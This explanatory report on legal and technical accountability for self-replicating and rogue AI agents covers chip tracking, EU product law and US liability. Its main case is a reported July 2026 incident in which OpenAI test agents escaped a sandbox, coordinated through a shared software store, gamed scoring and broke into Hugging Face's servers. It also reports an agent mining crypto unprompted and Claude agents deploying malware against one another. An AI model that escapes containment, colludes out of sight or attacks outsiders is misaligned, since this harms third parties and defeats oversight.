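A developer can also lose computing power to its own model. A research team affiliated with Alibaba was training an agent called ROME when internal security alarms went off. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the agent had tried to mine cryptocurrency without being prompted to. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that it did mine some.

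Mining takes chips away from the work their owner is paying for. At $1.50 per chip per hour, an agent that diverted eight chips for a day would waste $288 and delay the training. ROME did not copy itself onto anyone else's machines, so the people responsible for the agent bore this loss. They noticed it, tightened the agent's restrictions and changed its training. Someone whose machine hosts a replica has as much reason to want the waste to stop, but may not know about it and has no say in the model's training.

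### Are criminals the nearer danger?

Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that the more realistic concern for now is criminals using agents "to accelerate familiar attack chains". Watkins thinks the most capable models need too much hardware to copy themselves around the internet. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a company's network would also create a lot of suspicious traffic.

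Other evidence supports this view. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although models' measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Criminals also have easier options than copying a model. The tool that Symantec caught with its decoy looked for models that other people were already running.

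A more recent test weakens the claim that AI won't do this without being told to. Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model a machine each and asked them to translate a shared program into another programming language. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that their goals conflicted and they deployed self-replicating malware against one another. Anthropic had designed the test to resemble behaviour it had already seen in real use. But malware can replicate without containing a copy of the model, so this is not quite an AI copying itself.

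The argument from size is strong for the largest models but weaker for small ones. Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in a simulated network in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but not the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

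Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, as saying that the experiment "was engineered to succeed", because the researchers told the programs to spread and left the target machines without passwords. That is a fair objection to treating the result as a forecast of real outbreaks. It is a weaker objection to the TV-box experiment, which tested whether cheap hardware can run a useful model.

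On present evidence, a criminal is more likely than an AI acting alone to start a worm like this. The host's electricity bill would be the same either way, but if a criminal started the worm, police would have someone to look for.

### Who cleans up

The owner of a machine normally has to remove whatever has been copied onto it, and often doesn't. In 2022, US agencies published a warning about Cyclops Blink, a Russian botnet made up largely of hijacked office and home network equipment. One manufacturer released a removal tool the same day. Owners cleaned thousands of devices, but most of the devices originally infected were still infected in mid-March, according to the US Department of Justice. Some owners presumably never heard the warning, and others may not have known how to follow it.

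Internet providers can warn customers whose computers are infected, but they usually can't delete the program themselves. So in serious cases the state sometimes gets a court order and deletes it.

In the newest example, from November 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced that investigators had removed Gootloader, a malicious program, from more than 100 servers. Gootloader does not use AI, as far as anyone has reported. It had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, and criminals used it in ransomware attacks that cost at least 44 US victims about $28.8 million, or roughly $650,000 each. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks infected machines, worked with internet providers to find and notify other victims.

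Investigators could protect many computers by cleaning 100 servers because Gootloader's operators used hijacked websites to infect other machines. An AI worm may not rely on a small group of servers in this way. In the test by Guan and colleagues, every machine with its own copy of the model could carry on independently, so a clean-up would have to reach far more owners.

The difficulty is that the court gives permission in place of the owner. In April 2026, the FBI sent commands to private routers in the United States that Russian military intelligence had hijacked. The commands collected evidence, restored the routers' settings and blocked the hackers from getting back in. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* says that the FBI tested the commands extensively beforehand, that the commands did not collect the content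 of users' communications, and that owners can undo the changes by resetting the router. The FBI worked with internet providers to notify the owners, but being able to undo the changes does little for an owner who missed the notice.

Owners may also learn very late that the FBI has changed their computers. In August 2024, a court authorised the FBI to delete PlugX, a program used by Chinese state-backed hackers, and the government was able to delay telling the public until January 2025, The Record reported. By then the FBI had deleted it from more than 4,200 US computers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. Secrecy can stop hackers from reacting before the FBI finishes, but it also prevents the computers' owners from objecting. When the FBI first removed malicious code from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange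 email servers without the owners' prior knowledge, people in the industry worried about the precedent, PubKGroup noted.

The case for acting without the owner's consent is that an infected machine harms other people, and the owner has no right to let that continue. Asking every owner first would take weeks, and judging by the Cyclops Blink figures, many probably would not respond. This argument justifies a narrow command that stops the harm, but it is a weaker justification for searching the machine or changing anything else on it.

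AI replicas would make it harder to limit the command to the intruder's files. The files of an open-weight model are the same whether an intruder or the machine's owner installed them, so a command that deleted every copy of Qwen would also destroy legitimate ones. An owner can download a standard model again, but could lose months of work if they had adapted it. It would be safer for a court to let investigators stop the hostile program but leave the model's files alone until the owner has had a chance to look at them.

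Taxpayers fund the removal, but the host still has to find out what the intruder took or altered. Hosts abroad may get no help, because a US court order does not give the FBI authority over machines in other countries. Such an order would have covered one of the four machines in Palisade's chain. The French security company Sekoia, which had found a way to delete PlugX remotely, offered to help governments clean up machines in their own territory, and more than twenty countries responded, according to The Stack.

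Those that don't take part matter more when the program can spread again from a single copy. If investigators removed 99% of 1,000 replicas and the remaining ten doubled every three days, there would be 1,000 again in about 20 days, unless the machines' owners had fixed the weaknesses that let the replicas in.

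## What chip makers, device makers and cloud companies can see and must do

An AI agent that spreads to new machines runs on hardware that a company has sold or rents out. What the company can do about the agent depends mainly on whether it still has access to the machine. A chip maker normally loses access when it sells the chip, while a cloud company keeps the machine in a building it controls, knows who is paying, and can end the service the same day.

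### Selling a chip and renting one out

Nvidia's data-centre chips often pass through several companies, including server makers and resellers, before anyone uses them. Nvidia then cannot see what a chip is doing unless the owner runs software that reports back to Nvidia. The company can refuse repairs, software updates and further orders, but this does not stop the chip from working.

While chips are scarce, being able to order more matters a lot to buyers, especially neoclouds, which are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia asks neoclouds who their customers are and how much capacity each needs before allocating chips. A seller with this much bargaining power can learn some of what a cloud company knows. It would lose that power if the shortage ended, and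 it has none over buyers who don't need more chips.

Companies that send updates to the devices they have sold stay connected to those devices for longer. Google could put a 4 GB model on computers it did not own because Chrome updates itself. A router maker can likewise use updates to close a security hole or remove a hostile program. The maker may learn which software version a router is running, but it usually cannot see what the owner does with the router.

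A cloud company can tell the size of a job from its records better than it can tell the job's purpose. Suspending the customer's account stops the job and everything else the customer was running.

### Chips that report their location

US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the controls by buying the chips in other countries. Several proposals would therefore make chips report their location.

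The usual way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres of the server. An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer. A server in Singapore would wait at least 26 milliseconds for a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away.

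Cable detours and equipment delays make the location estimate less accurate. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to find the right building. The method also fails if someone extracts the secret key or keeps the chip off the internet. Inspectors have a reason to visit when a chip stops responding, but an honest owner's chip may have stopped because it broke.

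Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and combines signal delays with data from the servers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026), but it did not say when the requirement would start.

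The Chip Security Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in May 2025, would make such checks a legal duty. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but its own new requirement makes the industry's objection hard to defend. A better objection is that a tool that works with cooperative customers may not work against smugglers.

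The Chip Security Act may not lead to location-reporting chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". This could be software, hardware or periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be random because owners who know the date can hide the evidence. That seems right, and Commerce could require random inspections when it writes the detailed rules.

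By early December, the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act concerns chipmaking machines. Congress had not yet passed the package. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending.

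### Should chips have an off switch?

Besides tracking chips, Foster's early plan might have stopped them from starting up in restricted countries, according to PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*.

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, set out the company's objection to hardware off switches in August 2025. He argued that such a switch is a weakness owners can't remove, and that hackers and hostile states would try to take control of it. He considered a phone's remote-wipe feature different because it is optional software that the owner controls. He compared off switches to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993 with a built-in way for the authorities to decode messages. A researcher soon found a way around the government's access, and few people bought the chip.

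Suppose an off switch could disable 10,000 smuggled chips, but each year there was a 1% chance that an attacker would use it to stop a million legitimate chips for a week. At a rental price of $1.50 per chip per hour, the smugglers' customers would lose about $131 million of computing a year, while legitimate owners would lose an expected $2.5 million. On these figures, the switch looks worthwhile. But the rental price greatly understates the harm if some of the chips support hospitals or banks, and nobody knows whether 1% is a good guess.

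The benefit may also be much smaller than $131 million, because a remote switch can't reach a chip that stays off the internet. Engineers could instead design chips to stop working unless they received new permission every month. That would also disable offline chips, but an attacker could stop legitimate chips just by blocking the permissions.

The government that controls the switch could also misuse it. Data centre operators in other countries would have to trust the US government not to turn off their chips during a trade dispute. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any.

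Location checks without an off switch seem the better choice for now. If someone steals the keys, inspectors get false locations, but the chips keep running. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft Chip Security Act avoids mandatory off switches and bars features that disable chips without due process. It also excludes consumer hardware, so it would not address AI on home computers.

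### Knowing the cloud customer

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would have had to ask every customer whether they were foreign, and collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses used to reach each account. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

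The identity checks were based on an executive order from January 2021, and the reporting duty on President Biden's AI order of October 2023. Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. The Commerce Department had not finalized either requirement by then.

A narrower export-control rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, closes a gap that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy. An overseas data centre now needs a US licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, Faisal reports. Data centres already above the limit have until February 17, 2027. If the points follow the usual export-control formula, a B200 chip counts for about 36,000, so the limit is roughly 330 B200s.

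To apply the rule, a data centre has to know who its customers are and where they are based, though a front company could still hide the real customer. Congress is considering similar limits in the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce more power over such rentals, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

Officials designed these rules to protect national security, not to compensate people harmed by AI agents. Identity checks would still help those people, because a cloud company that has verified a customer's name can give it to a court. The checks would help much less if whoever ran the agent used a stolen identity or broke into someone else's account.

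### Rented chips and sealed computing

Customer checks work best when one company rents out many machines. On markets such as Akash and io.net, anyone can offer or rent chips. Hu and Rong point out that a protocol, rather than a contract, matches the two sides.

Suppose an operator rents an eight-chip server from each of 42 owners and pays in cryptocurrency. That makes 336 chips, slightly more than the roughly 330 in the export rule, but each owner sees only one small job from an unnamed account. Even if a public blockchain records every rental and the account that paid, it doesn't show who controls that account. The operator could also spread the rentals over several accounts. Requiring each owner to check passports would be hard to enforce, and many owners would probably stop offering their machines.

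Some hardware also hides the work from the person who runs the machine. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that protects a program and its data from everything else on the computer. The renter gets a signed statement from the processor identifying the program it has loaded, and sends confidential data only if the statement is correct. A hospital can use this to analyse patient records on a rented machine without trusting the machine's owner.

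Hu and Rong describe two services, Phala Network and Marlin, that offer sealed hardware on open markets. The chip's owner may not know the renter's name or what the program does. The owner can still unplug the machine, but sees only its electricity use and network traffic, which would look much the same for a translation service as for an agent planning a break-in.

Markets could require renters to show the signed statement to the chip's owner as well, and could accept only programs on a published list. This would keep out known malicious software, but also a lot of legitimate custom work. It would do little to prevent misuse of general-purpose agents, because an approved program can book flights or attack a database, depending on its instructions.

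### What contracts can divide

Cloud contracts usually assign each security task to whoever controls that part of the system. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), extends this approach to AI. It divides a system into five layers, from the business that uses it down to the model, and calls for each component to have exactly one accountable party.

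The more control a customer has, the more it is responsible for. A company that uses ChatGPT is responsible for how its staff use it and what data they enter, while the provider handles the model, the machines and the safety systems. A company that rents bare machines and installs its own model is responsible for nearly everything, though the cloud provider still has to keep its customers' machines separate from one another.

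CoSAI gives the example of an attacker who tricks a chatbot into revealing personal data. The model's developer is accountable for how easy the model is to trick, and the cloud company for containing the damage. The application's developer should have stopped the chatbot from reaching the data, and the company that deployed it should have decided which data the chatbot could use. This division of responsibility is useful after an incident, when the companies would otherwise blame one another.

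The rule that a single party is accountable gets harder to follow as agents become more independent. If a person starts each action, CoSAI holds that person or their organisation accountable. For the most independent agents, it splits accountability between the application's developer and the agent platform's supplier. It advises customers to demand contract clauses covering these agents' decisions, which suggests that the framework alone does not determine who pays.

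CoSAI's eight roles don't include outsiders harmed by the system, and a contract between other parties couldn't bind them. Suppose an operator's agent does $1 million of damage to another company's database, and the operator's contract limits the cloud company's liability to $50,000. The limit applies only to claims by the operator, so the database's owner can claim the full $1 million if tort law gives it a claim against the cloud company. But the owner normally can't enforce promises the cloud company made to the operator, such as a promise to watch for suspicious activity.

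The contract may also make the operator repay the cloud company for what it pays on outsiders' claims, but this moves the loss to the operator only if the operator has the money. An outsider has to rely on duties under legislation or tort law, and two recent EU laws add to these duties.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU regulation on the security of hardware and software products that connect to other devices or networks. It applies to makers anywhere in the world that sell in the EU. It mostly excludes cloud services that are not part of a product, which other EU rules cover.

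The reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026. A maker must report when it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. It has 24 hours to send an early warning to a national cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of having a fix or workaround for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. The maker must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

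These duties cover products already on the market. The rest of the Act applies mainly to products placed on the market from December 11, 2027. Makers will not be allowed to sell these products with known exploitable flaws, and will have to fix new ones throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Security updates will normally be free and, where suitable, install automatically unless the owner opts out.

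A maker that builds someone else's component into its product must check that component carefully. If it finds a flaw, it must tell the component's maker and deal with the risk in its own product. A maker that breaks the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines give makers a reason to be careful, but they go to the state and don't compensate anyone for losses.

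### The revised Product Liability Directive

Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a victim seeking compensation has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products that enter the market from December 9, 2026. Member states have to put it into national law, and victims in a state that is late generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a private company.

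Under the directive, software now counts as a product, including AI systems and programs that people use through the cloud. Open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. Renting out bare computing power is harder to classify, and courts may well treat it as a service that the directive doesn't cover.

A component's maker is liable if the component makes the whole product defective. The maker of the finished product is also liable if it included the component or agreed to its inclusion. When the maker is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the whole amount from any one of them (joint and several liability), and the companies can then settle among themselves how to divide it. None of them can use a contract to limit what the victim receives.

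Under the old directive, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The new one removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing security update within the maker's control. A maker has that control if it can supply updates, itself or through another company. It is not responsible if the owner fails to install an update it supplied.

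In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. It would create a single entry point for reporting incidents under various EU rules, but would not delay the Cyber Resilience Act or amend the Product Liability Directive.

### A router without updates

Suppose that in 2028 a household in the EU buys a new router made by a company outside the EU. Two years later, attackers find a flaw in a component that another company wrote. The router's maker learns of the attacks but releases no update. An AI agent gets in through the flaw. The router is too weak to run a language model, so the agent uses one on another hijacked machine, as in the worm experiment by Guan and colleagues. The agent breaks into a neighbour's home storage and destroys family photos that cost €900 to recover, along with work files that cost €4,000.

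Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the maker should have reported the attacks within 24 hours, told its users and fixed the flaw, since the router was still within its support period. A regulator could fine the maker for not doing so, but none of the money would go to the neighbour.

The neighbour can seek compensation under the Product Liability Directive without having bought the router. The directive covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes, so the neighbour can claim the €900 but not the €4,000. If the neighbour could have restored the photos from a backup for free, there would have been no loss to claim. The attackers' part in the damage does not reduce what the maker owes.

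Proving the claim is likely to be the hardest part. If the maker broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, the court presumes that the router was defective. The neighbour still has to link the agent to that router, which may have kept no useful record. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence once the neighbour shows that the claim is plausible, but few people will pay a lawyer and a technical expert to recover €900.

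If the claim succeeds, the neighbour can collect the €900 from the router's maker, the component's maker or the importer. The router's owner is not a manufacturer, so the owner's liability depends on national negligence law. An owner who never received an update has a much better defence than one who switched updates off and ignored warnings.

The result also depends on when the maker or importer first supplied that particular router to the EU market:

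| Router supplied | Must the maker report attacks in 2030? | Does the Act require security updates? | Can the neighbour claim for the photos under the directive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Mid-2027 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2028 | Yes | Yes, during the support period | Yes |

Many people keep a router for longer than five years, but the Act no longer requires updates once the support period ends. The neighbour could argue that the router was defective without an update that the maker could still have supplied. The maker would reply that the directive itself creates no duty to issue updates, and that nobody can expect support forever. Courts will have to decide. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the router went on the market, even if the router is still running.

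## Who is liable when an AI agent breaks into an outsider's systems

Nobody knew who had sent the agent that got in through the router, so the neighbour could claim only from the companies behind the router. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. This time it is known who ran the agents, but it is still unclear who has to pay under US law.

### The Hugging Face incident

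Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and use security flaws. Each agent had to break into a practice program and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. Most of the later trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a smaller part came from its public model GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

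Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and describe what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered one another through a shared software store, and used it as a message board. Within hours they could produce correct flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

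Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. They also copied data from some users' private datasets and put part of it in public repositories.

News reports put the number of agents at about 700 or about 1,200. Both figures come from METR's investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in total, so most never found it. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives both numbers correctly but says the attack lasted six days. The attack took about two and a half days, and six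 days is closer to how long the board was active before investigators stopped counting.

Hugging Face's costs are harder to estimate. The company had to investigate, shut the intruders out, replace stolen credentials and deal with the FBI. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, called the data loss reported by late July "fairly benign", since the agents had taken answers to a security test. The staff time may have cost more than the data was worth. If 20 engineers each spent 160 hours at $100 an hour, it would have cost $320,000. Investigating so many agents is also expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI gave them, mostly to have AI go through the agents' logs.

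Other developers have had similar incidents. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests. Meta said that a misconfigured test had let one of its models reach the internet and hack a company, and Google made a similar disclosure.

### Why the main hacking law fits badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US law against hacking, covers people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI apparently did not know they were there until a week after the attack ended. Leonard Bailey,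 who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson he would not look to this law for a charge as it stands.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued for criminal responsibility at a Senate hearing. If you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, he said, they would read like an indictment with a confession. The comparison is powerful because a company can be guilty of crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work. But the law can attribute an employee's state of mind to the employer, and Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company in the same way. Ohm's comparison seems better as an argument for changing the law than as a description of current law.

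Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI and cybersecurity, argues that the first company whose agents broke into an outsider's systems could say it didn't know they would do this, but a company that has seen several such incidents can't. This argument will get stronger with every incident. If one test run in 1,000 ends in a break-in, a developer that starts 10,000 runs can expect about ten break-ins, even though it doesn't know which computers they will affect.

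Criminal law doesn't usually treat statistical knowledge as intent. A railway company can predict that some people will die at its crossings every year, but it doesn't commit murder by running trains. Knowing about a risk and taking it anyway is closer to recklessness. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does have an offence of recklessly causing damage, but the damage must result from intentional access, so prosecutors would still have to show that the company intended the access.

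Prosecutors also have reasons to be cautious. If careless testing were enough for a hacking charge, a security researcher whose program accidentally accessed the wrong network could face prison. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has suggested that the bureau will concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes.

The Act also lets victims sue for compensation if they lose at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating an attack and restoring systems. These terms would help Hugging Face, but a victim must also prove that the access was intentional. The Act rules out civil claims for negligent design of software.

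### Negligence and the warnings before July 7

A victim who can't prove intent can sue for negligence. They have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused foreseeable harm of a kind that the law compensates.

OpenAI's own report is the best evidence on whether the break-in was foreseeable. In May, agents in training used the software store to leave one another notes, and by May 26 some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board. The on-call team advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after the store had crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the store offline and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. It restarted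 its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

Courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, rather than the exact route to it. By July 7, OpenAI had seen its agents escape onto the internet and take over a system they were only supposed to download software from. That weakens any defense that OpenAI fixed what it had found and the agents then escaped through a different flaw that nobody knew about. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board, but this probably wouldn't help much in court, because the law usually treats what employees learn at work as known to the company.

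Foreseeing a harm doesn't make someone negligent if preventing it would have cost too much. Suppose another two weeks of security checks would have cost OpenAI $2 million in delays. If there was a one-in-four chance of a break-in that would cost outsiders $10 million, the expected loss was $2.5 million, so OpenAI should have waited. If the chance was one in ten, the expected loss was $1 million, and a court might look for a cheaper precaution that OpenAI could have taken.

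OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. It had reasons not to let safeguards block the agents during a test of their full ability, but it seems it could have used the same technology to alert a person without interfering with the test.

The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. California's complaint says OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report says its own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, staff found evidence of a link to the attack the next day, and OpenAI then informed Hugging Face. A court would want to settle this because it affects how good OpenAI's monitoring looks, although both versions reflect poorly on it because the attack had already ended on July 13.

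Lawfare describes two things that can make negligence easier to prove. If a defendant broke a law designed to protect people from this kind of harm, courts often treat that as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. They also give a lot of weight to a failure to follow the industry's safety standards. But in July 2026 there was little agreement about how to test hundreds of cooperating agents. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that lawyers have long struggled to define the standard of care for software.

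US courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, where nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims from local businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Hugging Face could argue that the agents altered its systems, which is closer to property damage. A company that lost sales because Hugging Face was unavailable would have a weaker claim.

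### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. US law applies this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and to keeping wild animals.

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that negligence is too narrow a test for AI. When a driver runs someone over in a large car, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether they needed such a large car. Similarly, a court would probably examine how OpenAI secured its sandbox, but not whether it should have built such a persistent model. Strict liability makes the developer consider that too, because it has to pay for any accident that care fails to prevent.

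Suppose a test is worth $2 million to a developer. Reasonable precautions cost $500,000 and leave a 5% chance of a break-in that would cost outsiders $40 million, an expected loss of $2 million. Under negligence, a developer that takes these precautions isn't liable, so it runs the test and expects to gain $1.5 million, while outsiders bear the expected loss. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for any break-in, so it expects to lose $500,000 and cancels the test.

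Cancelling is the right decision only if nobody else benefits from the test. OpenAI says it runs these tests to design safeguards. If the results help other companies protect themselves and are worth $3 million to them, the test is worth $2.5 million after subtracting the precautions and the expected harm, but strict liability still stops it. Hyperdimensional makes a broader version of this objection, warning that tort liability could halt the software industry's growth. But if a test is that valuable to the public, it seems fairer for the state or the industry to subsidise it than for whichever company gets hacked to pay.

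Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that an AI developer might be like someone who owns a tiger and doesn't lock its cage. In law, though, the owner of an escaped tiger normally has to pay for the injuries it causes even if the cage was locked.

Courts may well refuse to impose strict liability for harm done by AI agents, even though they impose it for harm done by tigers. Strict liability usually requires an uncommon activity that creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Few companies test models like OpenAI's, so the activity is uncommon enough, but Hugging Face suffered no physical harm in the ordinary sense. Evidence of negligence can also weaken a strict liability claim, because the more convincingly a victim shows that ordinary care would have prevented the break-in, the harder it is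 to argue that reasonable care would not have been enough. A victim can still plead both and see which one the evidence supports.

Two weeks after the attack, Porcaro argued that advanced AI should be treated as an ultrahazardous activity. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that courts would impose strict liability on AI makers under current law.

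### California's suit and public nuisance

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it gave investigators little beyond public information and redacted messages.

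The suit relies on public nuisance and on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Much of the argument is about deception. If OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were misleading, the state may be able to win on that point without proving what the attack cost Hugging Face.

A public nuisance is something that interferes with the health, comfort or property of a community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. Government lawyers can ask a court to order the person responsible to end it. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself.

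OpenAI can object that the agents broke into only a small number of organisations, and that a risk of future attacks isn't the same as polluted air. US courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law should apply. In 2017, a California appeals court accepted a nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, and the companies eventually agreed to pay $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim against an opioid maker because it didn't want judges to use nuisance law to regulate the sale of lawful products. The claim against OpenAI is stronger than both in one respect, because OpenAI still controlled the tests when the harm occurred.

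Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost and to pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). Each defendant found responsible would face the penalty separately, and the suit names both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls.

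The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, each defendant would owe $200,000, and if it counted 700 attacking agents, each would owe $1.75 million. If it counted a million users who read a misleading promise, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson after counting individual misleading communications about a medical device.

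The penalties would go to public funds. An order to restore money could help some victims, but under the Unfair Competition Law such an order usually returns only what the defendant obtained from them. OpenAI got no money from Hugging Face by attacking it, so Hugging Face's repair bill may not qualify. To recover that bill, Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim. It could also sue over a public nuisance if it proved a special injury, different from the public's.

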